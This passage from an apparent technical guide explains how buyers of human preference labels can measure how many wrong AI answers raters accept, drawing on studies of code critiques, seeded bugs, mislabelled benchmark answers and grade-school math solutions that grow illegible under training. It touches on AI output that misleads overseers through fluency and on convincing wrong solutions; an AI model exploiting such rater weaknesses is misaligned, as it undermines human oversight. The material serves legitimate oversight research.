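Writers who scored above 90% made three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50%. Only 14% of specific statements were false, so counting details was a good way to judge how much a writer knew. But judges who knew little about a topic tended to credit false details too, while more knowledgeable judges partly discounted them. A language model can produce names and dates whether or not they are correct, and Bower and his co-authors warn that fluency and detail are likely to mislead readers of AI-generated text.

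Developers can make a model's wording more informative. Steyvers and his co-authors estimated what would happen if explanations expressed doubt when the model's internal probabilities were low and certainty when they were high. The chance that raters gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one rose from about 0.59 to between 0.65 and 0.69. The researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to fit this pattern, and they tuned the cut-offs on the same data, so the gain may be somewhat smaller in practice.

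### Measuring how much raters rely on looks

A buyer can estimate q and v from a set of pairs in which a reference verdict has established that one answer is right and the other wrong. One group of raters judges the pairs with no tools and only enough time to read them. The share they get right is q. A second group works under the usual conditions and gets a share p right, which gives

v = (p − q)/(1 − q)

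If q is 40% and p is 55%, then v is 25%. The calculation assumes that impressions are equally reliable on the pairs the second group does not check. With 200 pairs, each share is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so a small v is hard to distinguish from zero.

Raters' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with the help of retrieved sources or a model's explanations. Even when they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The time they spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099), though harder claims may have taken longer.

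To estimate how much weight raters give to correctness and to plausibility, the buyer of the labels has to change one while keeping the other fixed. An editor can make one copy of an answer sound more confident without changing its claims, and put a mistake into another copy without changing its style. If the confident tone raises ratings by more than the mistake lowers them, the raters are giving more weight to plausibility than to correctness, at least for changes of that size.

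To estimate κ, the buyer needs plausibility ratings from people who have not checked the answers, and reference verdicts on the same answers. For a single feature such as length, the buyer can compare right and wrong answers directly. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), a study of AI answers to radiology questions, makes this comparison separately for each way of running the model, because the set-up affects answer length. The answers should come from the policy the buyer is training, and the buyer needs to repeat the estimate as training changes the answers.

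## Measuring how many errors raters catch

The estimates of q, v and κ all require answers whose correctness someone has already established. With the same answers, a buyer can measure directly how many errors raters catch. The test has three steps:

1. Assemble correct and wrong answers, each with a reference verdict. They should come from the policy whose answers the raters normally judge, and cover the same kinds of prompt.
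2. Have raters judge the answers blind, so that they see neither the reference verdict nor any sign that an item is a test. The time budget, pay, tools and form should be the usual ones.
3. Compute the catch rate from the wrong answers and the false alarm rate from the correct ones, and report the two separately.

A supplier that knows which items are tests can give them to its best raters, so the buyer should mix them into ordinary batches. The buyer has to remove the test items afterwards, or the wrong answers that raters accepted will end up in the reward model's training data.

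Suppose raters accept 94 of 200 wrong answers. The false acceptance rate is 47%, and its margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 200) = 0.07

or seven percentage points either way. With 50 wrong answers the margin would be 14 points, and with 800 it would be 3.5. Adding correct answers to the test does nothing to narrow it. If 20% of the policy's answers are wrong, the buyer needs reference verdicts on about 1,000 answers to find 200 wrong ones.

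The formula also holds only if the 200 verdicts are independent. If five raters each judge the same 40 wrong answers, they produce 200 verdicts, but all five may miss the same well-hidden error. If verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 give only as much information as about 91 independent ones, and the margin grows to ten points. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on errors inserted into research manuscripts, accounts for this by grouping the verdicts by error, in 145 groups. A similar problem arises if two raters do all the judging, because the result then describes those two people better than it describes the supplier's workforce.

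### From error rates to accepted answers

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, the catch rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 10%. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The raters accepted 820 answers, of which 12% are wrong, down from 20% in the full set. They flagged the other 180, of which 44% are correct, so a buyer who pays experts to repair every flagged answer will spend almost half the money on answers that needed no repair.

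In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers re-examined 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors in texts generated from data. They judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. Even a low false alarm rate can produce this result when errors are rare. If five sentences in 100 are wrong, and raters flag half of those and 3% of the others, more than half of their flags are mistaken.

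### Why accuracy and agreement can look good

The raters in the table are right about 82% of the answers, only two points more than someone who accepts everything unread.

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and raters catch only 20% of the wrong answers and wrongly flag 5% of the correct ones. They judge 80% of all answers correctly. If their errors are independent, two raters agree on 86% of answers, but mainly because both accept nearly everything, so their high agreement doesn't show that they catch errors.

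Buyers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

These two raters each flag 8% of all answers, so chance alone would make them agree on 85%. Kappa is about 0.05, and a value this close to zero correctly suggests that something is wrong. If the two raters instead miss exactly the same wrong answers, perhaps because those answers look convincing, agreement rises to 92% and kappa to 0.48, which many people would call moderate agreement. Each rater still misses 80% of the errors. Agreement between raters, even corrected for chance, can therefore rise because they miss the same errors. Only a comparison of their judgments with whether the answers are actually correct, or a test designed to detect shared error, will reveal this.

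### Seeded errors

The easiest way to get wrong answers is to add mistakes to correct ones. An editor takes an answer that has passed a thorough review, puts one mistake into it, and records what the mistake is and how to check for it. A second person confirms that the altered answer is wrong. One group of raters then judges the altered version, and another judges the original.

The comparison with the original matters because raters can reject an altered answer for reasons unrelated to the seeded error. Suppose they reject 50% of the altered answers and 14% of the originals. If the other reasons apply equally to both versions, the seeded error led raters to reject (0.50 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14), or 42%, of the answers they would otherwise have accepted.

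Some of the rejections in the 14% may be justified. Suppose 20 of 200 originals contain a natural error that the review missed. If raters catch ten of these and wrongly flag 18 of the other 180, they reject 28 originals. The apparent false alarm rate is 14%, but the real one is 10%. If an editor skips the review of the originals, raters who notice real mistakes will be recorded as raising false alarms.

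Asking raters to describe the error avoids crediting them for lucky rejections, but someone then has to decide whether the description matches the known error. In *FLAWS* (2025), which tests whether AI models can find errors inserted into scientific papers, two annotators disagreed on 32 of 285 such decisions, or 11%. McAleese and colleagues found that raters comparing two critiques of a program agreed more often when they could refer to a written description of an inserted bug.

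The main weakness of seeded errors is that the editor chooses them. In OpenAI's seeded-bug study, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that an AI critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. On average, these bugs were more severe and harder to catch than bugs that raters had found in ordinary work. A low catch rate on such bugs is weak evidence of how many of the policy's everyday mistakes raters would miss.

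Seeded errors can also be too easy to catch. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a "2.25× speed-up" becomes "2.5×" in a paper's abstract while the results section still gives 2.25. In another, authors claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline" but report a p-value of 0.08, which by the usual convention is not significant. A careful reader can find both errors using only the paper. But a language model that invents a figure may repeat it consistently throughout its answer, and a rater then has to check it against another source.

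The measured catch rate depends on the mix of planted errors. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), an AI model looked for planted errors in documents. In the runs it completed, it found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of statements whose meaning the researchers had reversed. The sample was small, and people may find different errors hard. But if human raters caught errors at these rates, a test set of mostly absurd insertions would give a catch rate of nearly 75%, even if the policy's real mistakes all resembled the reversed statements and raters caught only half of them.

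Researchers try to make seeded errors more realistic by filtering them. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test on financial documents, GPT-4o first checked that each error suited its context. Five experts then removed errors that could create further, unintended ones, and the researchers limited the number of errors per document. Filtering can also distort the mix of error types. In *FLAWS*, one step removed nearly all implementation errors. A buyer can reduce both problems by first classifying a few dozen natural errors from the policy and then seeding each type in the proportion found in that sample.

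### Natural errors

Errors that the policy made itself are realistic, but someone has to find them. The sound method is to check every answer in a random sample with the same thorough procedure, such as automatic tests or slow expert review, whether or not the answer looks suspicious. If expert review takes an hour per answer, finding 200 wrong answers among 1,000 takes 1,000 hours.

Automatic tests are cheaper, but they find only the errors that the people who wrote them thought to test for. If no test tries a path in /safedir-old, the insecure function from the first example passes and enters the test set as a correct answer. A rater who notices the flaw is then scored as raising a false alarm.

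Buyers can save time by collecting errors that raters have already reported, but these errors are easy ones, because a person has already caught each of them. McAleese and colleagues note that this applies to the natural bugs in their own study, which came from answers that a rater had scored low for a clear fault.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose half of all errors are easy to catch and half are hard, and each rater catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each rater then catches 50% of errors overall. The table shows what share of different sets of errors a second rater with the same abilities would catch.

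| Set of errors | Share that are easy | Second rater's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 50% | 50% |
| Errors the first rater caught | 80% | 68% |
| Errors the first rater missed | 20% | 32% |

A buyer who tests raters on previously reported errors would conclude that they catch about two thirds of errors, when they catch half.

### Second ratings of accepted answers

In the quickest kind of audit (the last row of the table), a second rater judges answers that a first rater accepted. No one has to seed errors or write a reference verdict. But this audit measures how often the two raters disagree, and the errors that are hardest for the first rater to catch are also the hardest for the second.

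If 12% of accepted answers are wrong and the second rater catches 32% of these, she will correctly reject about 4% of all accepted answers. She will also reject some correct answers, and without a reference verdict the buyer can't tell which rejections are mistaken. If she rejects 10% of the correct answers, her rejections will total nearly 13% of all accepted answers. This is close to the true share of wrong answers only by coincidence, since more than two thirds of her rejections are mistaken.

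In an audit of this kind by McAleese and colleagues, a second rater gave low scores to 6% of the ChatGPT answers that had been marked "flawless". Among answers in which an AI critic had identified a problem, the share was 24% when the second rater could read the critique. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so it doesn't show that the critique quadrupled the number of errors found. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. The critique may also have persuaded some raters of faults that weren't there. Neither figure measures the share of "flawless" answers that are wrong.

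### When raters expect errors

A rater who knows she is being tested has a reason to look harder than usual. She may run an extra check on each answer, which raises her catch rate above its everyday level, or she may simply reject answers more readily, which raises both her catch rate and her false alarm rate. The standard model of detection assumes that right and wrong answers produce normally distributed impressions of equal spread. Under this model, a rater with a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10% could reach a catch rate of 73% just by flagging more answers, but her false alarm rate would rise to 25%. She would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though a buyer who saw only the catch rate would think she had improved.

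Raters may check more carefully than usual when half the answers in a batch are wrong, even if nobody tells them it is a test, because they will notice how many errors they are finding. Mixing 200 seeded wrong answers into 4,000 ordinary ones raises the share of wrong answers only from 20% to 24%. Some suppliers will want to tell raters that their work includes hidden tests. If they do so all year round, any extra care is part of the raters' normal work, and the test measures it correctly.

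### When the reference verdict is wrong

Every rate so far depends on the reference verdict being correct. But experts' answers to difficult questions contain many errors, even when other experts have reviewed them.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems for testing AI models. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve. According to a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by the research institute Epoch AI, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of these flags were valid. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the revision of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some corrections may have changed only a problem's wording and not its answer, so at most 42% of the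 original problems are known to have had a wrong answer.

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an outside audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which concluded from the published literature that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading. The experts who reviewed the questions before release spent only a few minutes on each, and the organisers did not require a full accuracy check, so the reviewers had the same trouble checking answers that raters of ordinary answers have.

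The way the questions were selected probably increased the share with wrong answers in the key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping a question only if leading AI models failed it, then sending it to reviewers. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the rest. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that the models can't solve. It also keeps all 50 with a wrong key, because a model that solves one of these appears to have failed. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% before any reviewer sees the questions. A buyer who builds a test set from answers on which an AI model and an expert disagree will collect the expert's mistakes in the same way.

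Errors in the reference verdicts can make the measured catch rate too low or too high. In the earlier table, 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and raters catch half of them. If the reference is wrong about a random 10% of answers, the answers it marks as wrong include 180 that are wrong and 80 that are correct. Raters flag 98 of these 260, so the measured catch rate is 38%. But if the reference misses 50 of the 200 wrong answers, and raters miss the same 50, raters appear to catch 100 of 150 errors, or 67%. The second case is likely when the experts who supplied the reference worked quickly and relied on the same impressions as the raters.

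### Using a second reference

A buyer can limit the effect of mistakes in the expert verdicts by obtaining a second set from experts who have not seen the first set or the raters' labels, since an expert who starts from a colleague's solution may repeat its mistake. Ideally, the second expert uses a different method, such as running the program if the first expert only read it.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, and staff experts at Alibaba then weighed the evidence. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the staff experts chose between or combined them. The staff experts passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected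 only the explanation, so these counts do not give the share of wrong answers.

One revised question was about a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The task was to give the share of words the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer key gave a figure below one to account for small numerical differences produced by hardware. In theory the share is exactly one, so a rater who knew the theory would have failed this item.

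GPT-5.2's accuracy on the text questions with such mistakes rose from 14% to 52% after Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer. Part of that gain could be circular, because the models' attempts helped the experts decide which questions to revise. Buyers can follow the example of the uncertain group by leaving out answers that no available expert can settle and stating how many they left out.

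The next table uses invented counts to show how to work with two references when no one has resolved their disagreements. According to the first reference, 200 of the 500 answers are wrong, and raters accepted 94 of these.

| First reference | Second reference | Answers | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 170 | 74 |
| Wrong | Correct | 30 | 20 |
| Correct | Wrong | 10 | 9 |
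| Correct | Correct | 290 | 261 |

The references disagree about 40 answers, or 8%. One of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 8%. The false acceptance rate is highest if the disputed answers are wrong wherever raters accepted them and correct wherever raters flagged them, which gives 103 of 199, or 52%. The opposite assumption gives the lowest rate, 74 of 181, or 41%. The first reference alone gave 47%, so disputed verdicts could move the result by about five or six points, on top of the seven-point margin for sampling. A third expert can settle the 40 disputes and replace the range with a single figure for much less than reviewing all 500 answers again would cost.

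The second reference has to cover answers marked correct in the first, because raters are most likely to have missed errors there. It also has to cover answers on which the raters and the first reference agree. If the buyer rechecks only their disagreements, every correction will favour the raters, and no one will find the mistakes that the raters and the first reference share.

The range does not account for errors that both references miss. If 20 of the 290 answers that both references marked correct are wrong, and raters accepted all 20, the highest possible false acceptance rate rises from 52% to 56%. Seeded errors help here because the editor who put a mistake into an answer knows it is there, even if every later reader overlooks it.

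## Code: how many bugs raters find

Programmers have accepted wrong answers and overlooked planted bugs even when they were free to run the code, in one study after spending most of an hour on each program. A program should be one of the easiest answers to check, because a rater can run it and see what it does, and this exposes many faults.

### What checking a program involves

A rater can read the code, run it on an example, write tests for it, and look up the libraries it uses. Each check finds some bugs and tends to miss others.

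| Check | Often reveals | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Missing steps, ignored parts of the request | Unfamiliar behaviour of the language or a library |
| Running an example | Crashes, plainly wrong output | Faults that appear only on other inputs |
| Writing tests | Faults at the limits, such as empty lists or leap years | Requirements the rater has misunderstood |
| Looking up a library | Functions that don't exist or do something else | Mistakes in the program's own logic |

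McAleese and colleagues give an example of a planted bug in a Python function that should return n empty lists. The correct version creates n separate lists, but the altered version, `[[]] * n`, repeats the same list n times. Both print `[[], [], []]` for n = 3, and a rater who also tries 0 and 1,000 will get the right output each time. She will see the bug only if she adds an item to one of the lists and finds that it appears in all of them.

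This bug doesn't show up for any value of n, so running the function with more values would not help. To find it, the rater has to know how Python repeats a list, or think of changing the result after the function has returned it.

Other bugs are invisible to anyone who doesn't know the field the program is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests of AI reviewers on functions with one planted bug each. One function calculates an insurance premium for part of a year by always dividing by 365, although the convention is to use the actual number of days. Another schedules aircraft maintenance only when an aircraft has passed its limits on both hours and flight cycles, although passing either should be enough. Both functions run without errors. The AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. A human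 rater who doesn't know the convention may use the same wrong rule to calculate the expected result, and the function will then pass her test.

Models often supply tests along with their code, and a rater in a hurry may only run those tests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that AI-written tests are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people, even when the AI-written tests run and pass. If a model misinterprets the request, its tests are likely to contain the same mistake.

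### Judging code with and without running it

Many interfaces for comparing answers show only text. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that also runs the code. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site shows both programs running before the user votes. The user can click through the results and edit the code. The site waits until both programs have finished before showing either one, so that a faster model doesn't gain votes by appearing first.

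In one example, two models write a web page for a photo gallery. Both programs look reasonable as text, but only one produces a working grid of pictures when run. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers analysed 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user exchanged at least two rounds of messages and ran the code.

When AI models judged the same conversations, most of them agreed with the human votes considerably more often if they had the results of running the code. Some of this improvement is to be expected, since the voters had seen the programs run too. The comparison also measures agreement with voters, who can be wrong. For a web page or a game, much of what the user asked for is visible on the screen, but running the two /safedir functions on ordinary files shows no difference between them.

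McAleese and colleagues gave OpenAI's contractors, who could not run code, pairs of solutions to difficult programming contest problems. One solution in each pair passed the problem's tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the researchers could assemble sets of pairs in which the contractors struggled to tell the passing solution from the failing one.

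Showing the contractors an AI model's critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the critic had too little computing power. They had sampled many solutions to each problem to find one that passed, but only one critique per solution.

The contest experiment comes closer than most to measuring the accuracy of preference labels, because every pair has a known winner. A buyer of labels can measure how much running code helps raters by giving such pairs to two groups, letting only one group run the programs, and comparing how often each picks the right solution.

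### Programmers who accepted wrong answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared each reply with the accepted human answer and consulted documentation and tutorials. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies. Of the errors in code, only 2% were syntax errors, which running the code once would normally expose. Another 48% were logic errors, and 39% were incorrect uses of a library or function.

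The researchers then recruited 12 programmers: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and a software engineer, with three to eight years' experience. For each question, the participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in the same format. They rated both answers for correctness and other qualities, then chose the one they preferred. ChatGPT's answers were wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants could run code and search the web, but could not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question.

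The raters failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. All of them had copied or tested code from at least one answer in a programming editor. Ten said they also read the answers for flaws in the reasoning, and seven said they looked up terms they didn't know.

Each participant used the full 20 minutes allowed. Together they judged 56 pairs, an average of just over four minutes per pair, including the rating form. The researchers spent about 216 person-hours labelling the 517 ChatGPT answers, or 25 minutes per answer, though they also judged whether the answers were complete and concise.

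The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of pairs, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so this figure would have been about 63% if participants had ignored correctness. They chose ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 77% and 63% could be due to chance.

The wrong answer won in 27% of all pairs (35% × 77%), which is a more useful figure for a buyer of labels. If participants judged the eight questions equally often, ChatGPT's answer was wrong in 62.5% of pairs and won about 43% of those. Their choices between a wrong ChatGPT answer and an accepted human one were therefore only moderately better than chance, even though they rated the human answers as more correct overall, with an average of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT.

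When the researchers asked participants about the errors they had missed, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and overlooking errors, though with only 12 participants they could easily have missed one.

These percentages are rough because twelve people judging five wrong ChatGPT answers give at most 60 verdicts. If all 60 were independent, the margin of error on the 39% would be 12 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the participants judged the same few answers. A different choice of questions could have produced quite a different result.

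### Fifty minutes for each program

Raters at OpenAI found fewer bugs than AI models did, even though they took much longer. In the seeded-bug study, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to write critiques of programs. The contractors came from the pool used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task, which they did only 4% of the time.

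Two AI models also wrote critiques. One was ChatGPT, prompted to review code. The other was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that the researchers had trained to criticise programs, mostly ones with seeded bugs. Contractors scored the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. Using a description of the seeded bug, they judged, among other things, whether each critique pointed it out.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more seeded bugs than the contractors did. The paper plots the catch rates as bars without giving percentages. The people who inserted the bugs had looked for ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, so a choice of bugs that suited the models does not explain the gap. CriticGPT's special training does not explain it either, since ChatGPT also beat the contractors.

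After reading the critiques, the researchers offered three explanations, in order of importance:

1. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments.
2. They sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

The researchers based this order on their judgement, not on a further experiment, but it matters to a buyer. If raters stop looking too soon, the buyer can ask them to list every serious problem and pay them for the extra time. That won't help a rater who has never used the library in question.

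The first explanation also affects what the catch rate means. A contractor who stopped after finding some other serious fault would count as having missed the seeded bug, even though she had a good reason to reject the program, which is all a preference label requires. A model that lists many possible problems has more chances to include the seeded one, and CriticGPT commented on about four places per program on average. The study is therefore a better measure of how thorough the reviews were than of how many wrong programs the contractors would have accepted.

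The researchers regard these contractors as representative of the experienced people OpenAI was using, but think some people could surely outperform the models. They also asked contractors which critiques they preferred overall. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided contractor's in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, and they preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time on seeded bugs. These preferences are weaker evidence than the catch rates because, as the researchers point out, style can affect such choices and a contractor may struggle to verify an obscure claim about a program. Raters can therefore prefer a critique because it seems plausible, as they can with answers.

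The audit of "flawless" answers in the same paper adds little about code, because most of the tasks in it were not programming tasks.

### Bugs that aren't there

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and unimportant problems that the researchers call nitpicks. In the /safedir function, it correctly identified the unsafe path test. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading and for error messages that might reveal sensitive details. The researchers think it overstated these problems. It made two criticisms of a short encryption program that a person had written, and at least one was false.

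A rater who believes a false bug report may reject a correct program. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary of its own research, reports that raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs that did not exist.

To find out whether people could filter out false complaints, the researchers gave some contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their critiques covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's, and much better than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of the unaided contractors. We would expect this if the contractors mainly removed false complaints and left most of the searching to the model.

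Other contractors preferred the joint critiques to unaided ones in 60% of comparisons on natural bugs. CriticGPT's own critiques were preferred in 63% of their comparisons, and the difference is within the margin of error.

Whether help from a critic improves labels depends on how many extra bugs raters catch, how many false complaints they accept, and what kind of label the buyer wants. In an invented example, a critic raises the share of wrong programs that raters catch from 50% to 70%, but also raises the share of correct programs they reject from 10% to 20%. If raters judge 1,000 programs one at a time and 200 are wrong, they catch 40 more wrong programs but reject 80 more correct ones, so the share of correct verdicts falls from 82% to 78%.

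The same critic improves comparisons between a correct program and a wrong one. If a rater judges the two independently, and tosses a coin when she accepts both or rejects both, then

share of right labels = 1/2 + (catch rate − false alarm rate)/2

With the critic's help, this share rises from 70% to 75%. When raters compare programs, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate cancels a one-point rise in the catch rate. When they judge programs one at a time and 20% are wrong, it cancels a four-point rise, because there are four times as many correct programs to reject by mistake as wrong ones to catch.

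The researchers could make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems, but they did not know how many it should list to produce the best labels. They also did not train a model on labels made with its help, because that would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but warned that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases.

### Short functions

Kabir's study suggests a false acceptance rate of about 40% for a short program that a rater has a few minutes to judge. Sampling error alone gives a range of 27% to 52%. The participants were mostly students, and many of the errors were in explanations rather than code, so a buyer should treat the 40% figure as a starting point for planning and test the supplier's own raters.

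More time should help, but it is hard to work out how much. The contractors in OpenAI's study spent many times as long on each program, but they were looking for harder bugs, and the researchers counted the bugs they mentioned rather than the programs they rejected. Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes per program and used yet another set of tasks. Plotting the three studies on one graph of catch rate against time would therefore be misleading.

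Models have also improved since these studies. *Vibe Coding* reports that two older tests of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, no longer separate the leading models, because generating the code is no longer the main difficulty when a task is self-contained and fully specified. If a buyer commissions labels on functions of this kind, fewer of the functions will be wrong than in the earlier studies.

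The bugs that remain may be harder to find, though. Some of GPT-3.5's mistakes were blatant, such as a loop set to run only while a number is both below 0 and above 10, which a programmer reading carefully can see will never run. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that they most often report functional and stability bugs. It also says that some errors involving specialised fields or complex meaning still need a person to resolve them. If current models mostly make mistakes of this sort in short functions, raters with a few minutes could miss more than 40% of them.

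### Large repositories

In 2026, AI agents often change several files at once in a repository, the full collection of files that makes up a piece of software. The catch rates above are a poor guide to this work. The programs in OpenAI's study were short, and the answers in its training data averaged between 300 and 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The contractors did not have to navigate a repository, and the researchers did not investigate bugs spread over many lines.

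A change to a repository can be wrong even if every new function is right on its own. For example, one function may start returning a price in cents while another, in a file the agent never opened, still expects dollars. Ten functions form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. In most pairs the functions don't affect each other, but the rater has to work out in which pairs they do.

Longer changes also take longer to check. At the contractors' pace of 50 minutes per program, a change 20 times as long would take about 17 hours, not including time to read the existing code it affects. Some faults take even longer to appear. *Vibe Coding* reports that the short-term productivity gains from AI seem to come with code that gradually becomes harder to change safely. A rater who only sees that one change works is unlikely to notice this.

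Raters won't necessarily do worse on repositories. A mature repository comes with tests that its developers wrote over years, and a rater can run them with one command. A long change may also contain several bugs, and the rater needs to find only one serious bug to reject it. Whether these advantages outweigh the difficulties of repository work will vary by project, so a buyer who needs a catch rate for such work has to seed bugs in changes to real repositories, including bugs that involve more than one file.

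## Mathematics: how many wrong solutions and proofs raters accept

A rater can't run a written argument the way she can run a program, so she checks mathematics mostly by reading carefully. How much she has to read depends on whether she is judging a final answer, one step or a whole proof. The table gives rough estimates of the effort involved.

| What she checks | How | Cost | What can still be wrong |
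|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Compares it with a known answer, or substitutes it into the problem | Seconds | The reasoning |
| One step | Redoes it, or tries it with a number | Seconds to minutes | Every other step |
| Whole proof | Examines each step, and whether the steps together prove the theorem | Minutes for a school exercise, days or more for research | A gap she overlooked |

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem about a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The numerator is 14. A rater can confirm this without seeing any working, because 3 × 14 − 7 = 35 and 14/35 = 2/5.

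A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 36/63 into 1 instead of 4/7. A buyer who wants the model to explain its answers, or to solve the next problem too, should care about the reasoning, though one who only wants answers may not.

Raters cannot check a proof by comparing its final answer with a known one, because the question already states the conclusion. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a short example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and claims that both factors are non-negative. Substituting x = 0 exposes the error, since the original expression equals 1 and the faulty product equals −1. Testing values of x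 in the theorem alone would not reveal it, because the theorem is true.

Long proofs also give a rater more chances to reject a sound step by mistake. A rater who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps rejects about 10% of sound ten-step proofs and about 40% of sound fifty-step proofs.

### School problems in 45 seconds

Even school mathematics is hard to judge when raters have very little time and the solution is badly written. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. They then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The solutions came from before this training and from two later points in it, and half were correct.

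The contractors had to judge the whole solution, not just its answer, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. One sample task, about the combined weight of five animals in a container, has about 240 words plus a long sum. Reading it takes nearly a minute at the speed assumed in the earlier time-budget examples. According to the instructions, contractors might not finish reading and should guess if time ran out.

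At first, the contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As the model's training continued, they became noticeably less accurate and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself could not solve reliably. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on the earlier ones. These errors include rejecting correct solutions as well as accepting wrong ones, so the false acceptance rate did not necessarily double.

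Training did not reward the model for impressing the contractors, because it did not use their verdicts. The model's solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were usually right. Developers now train many models against automatic checks of final answers, so the solutions that a buyer sends to raters could also become long and unintelligible. The experiment doesn't show how well a rater with ten minutes and a calculator could judge such solutions.

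The accuracy figures are probably a little higher than an ordinary workforce would achieve. The researchers began with 75 contractors and excluded four whose verdicts were no better than chance. A buyer who doesn't test raters can't identify such people to exclude them.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge correctly. By the end of this training, contractors judged its solutions about as well as solutions it wrote before any training. However, its accuracy on the problems improved only about half as much as that of the model trained purely for correct answers.

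*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The researchers report that the solutions became more readable and no less accurate, but they left tests with human readers to future work.

### Solutions written to be wrong but convincing

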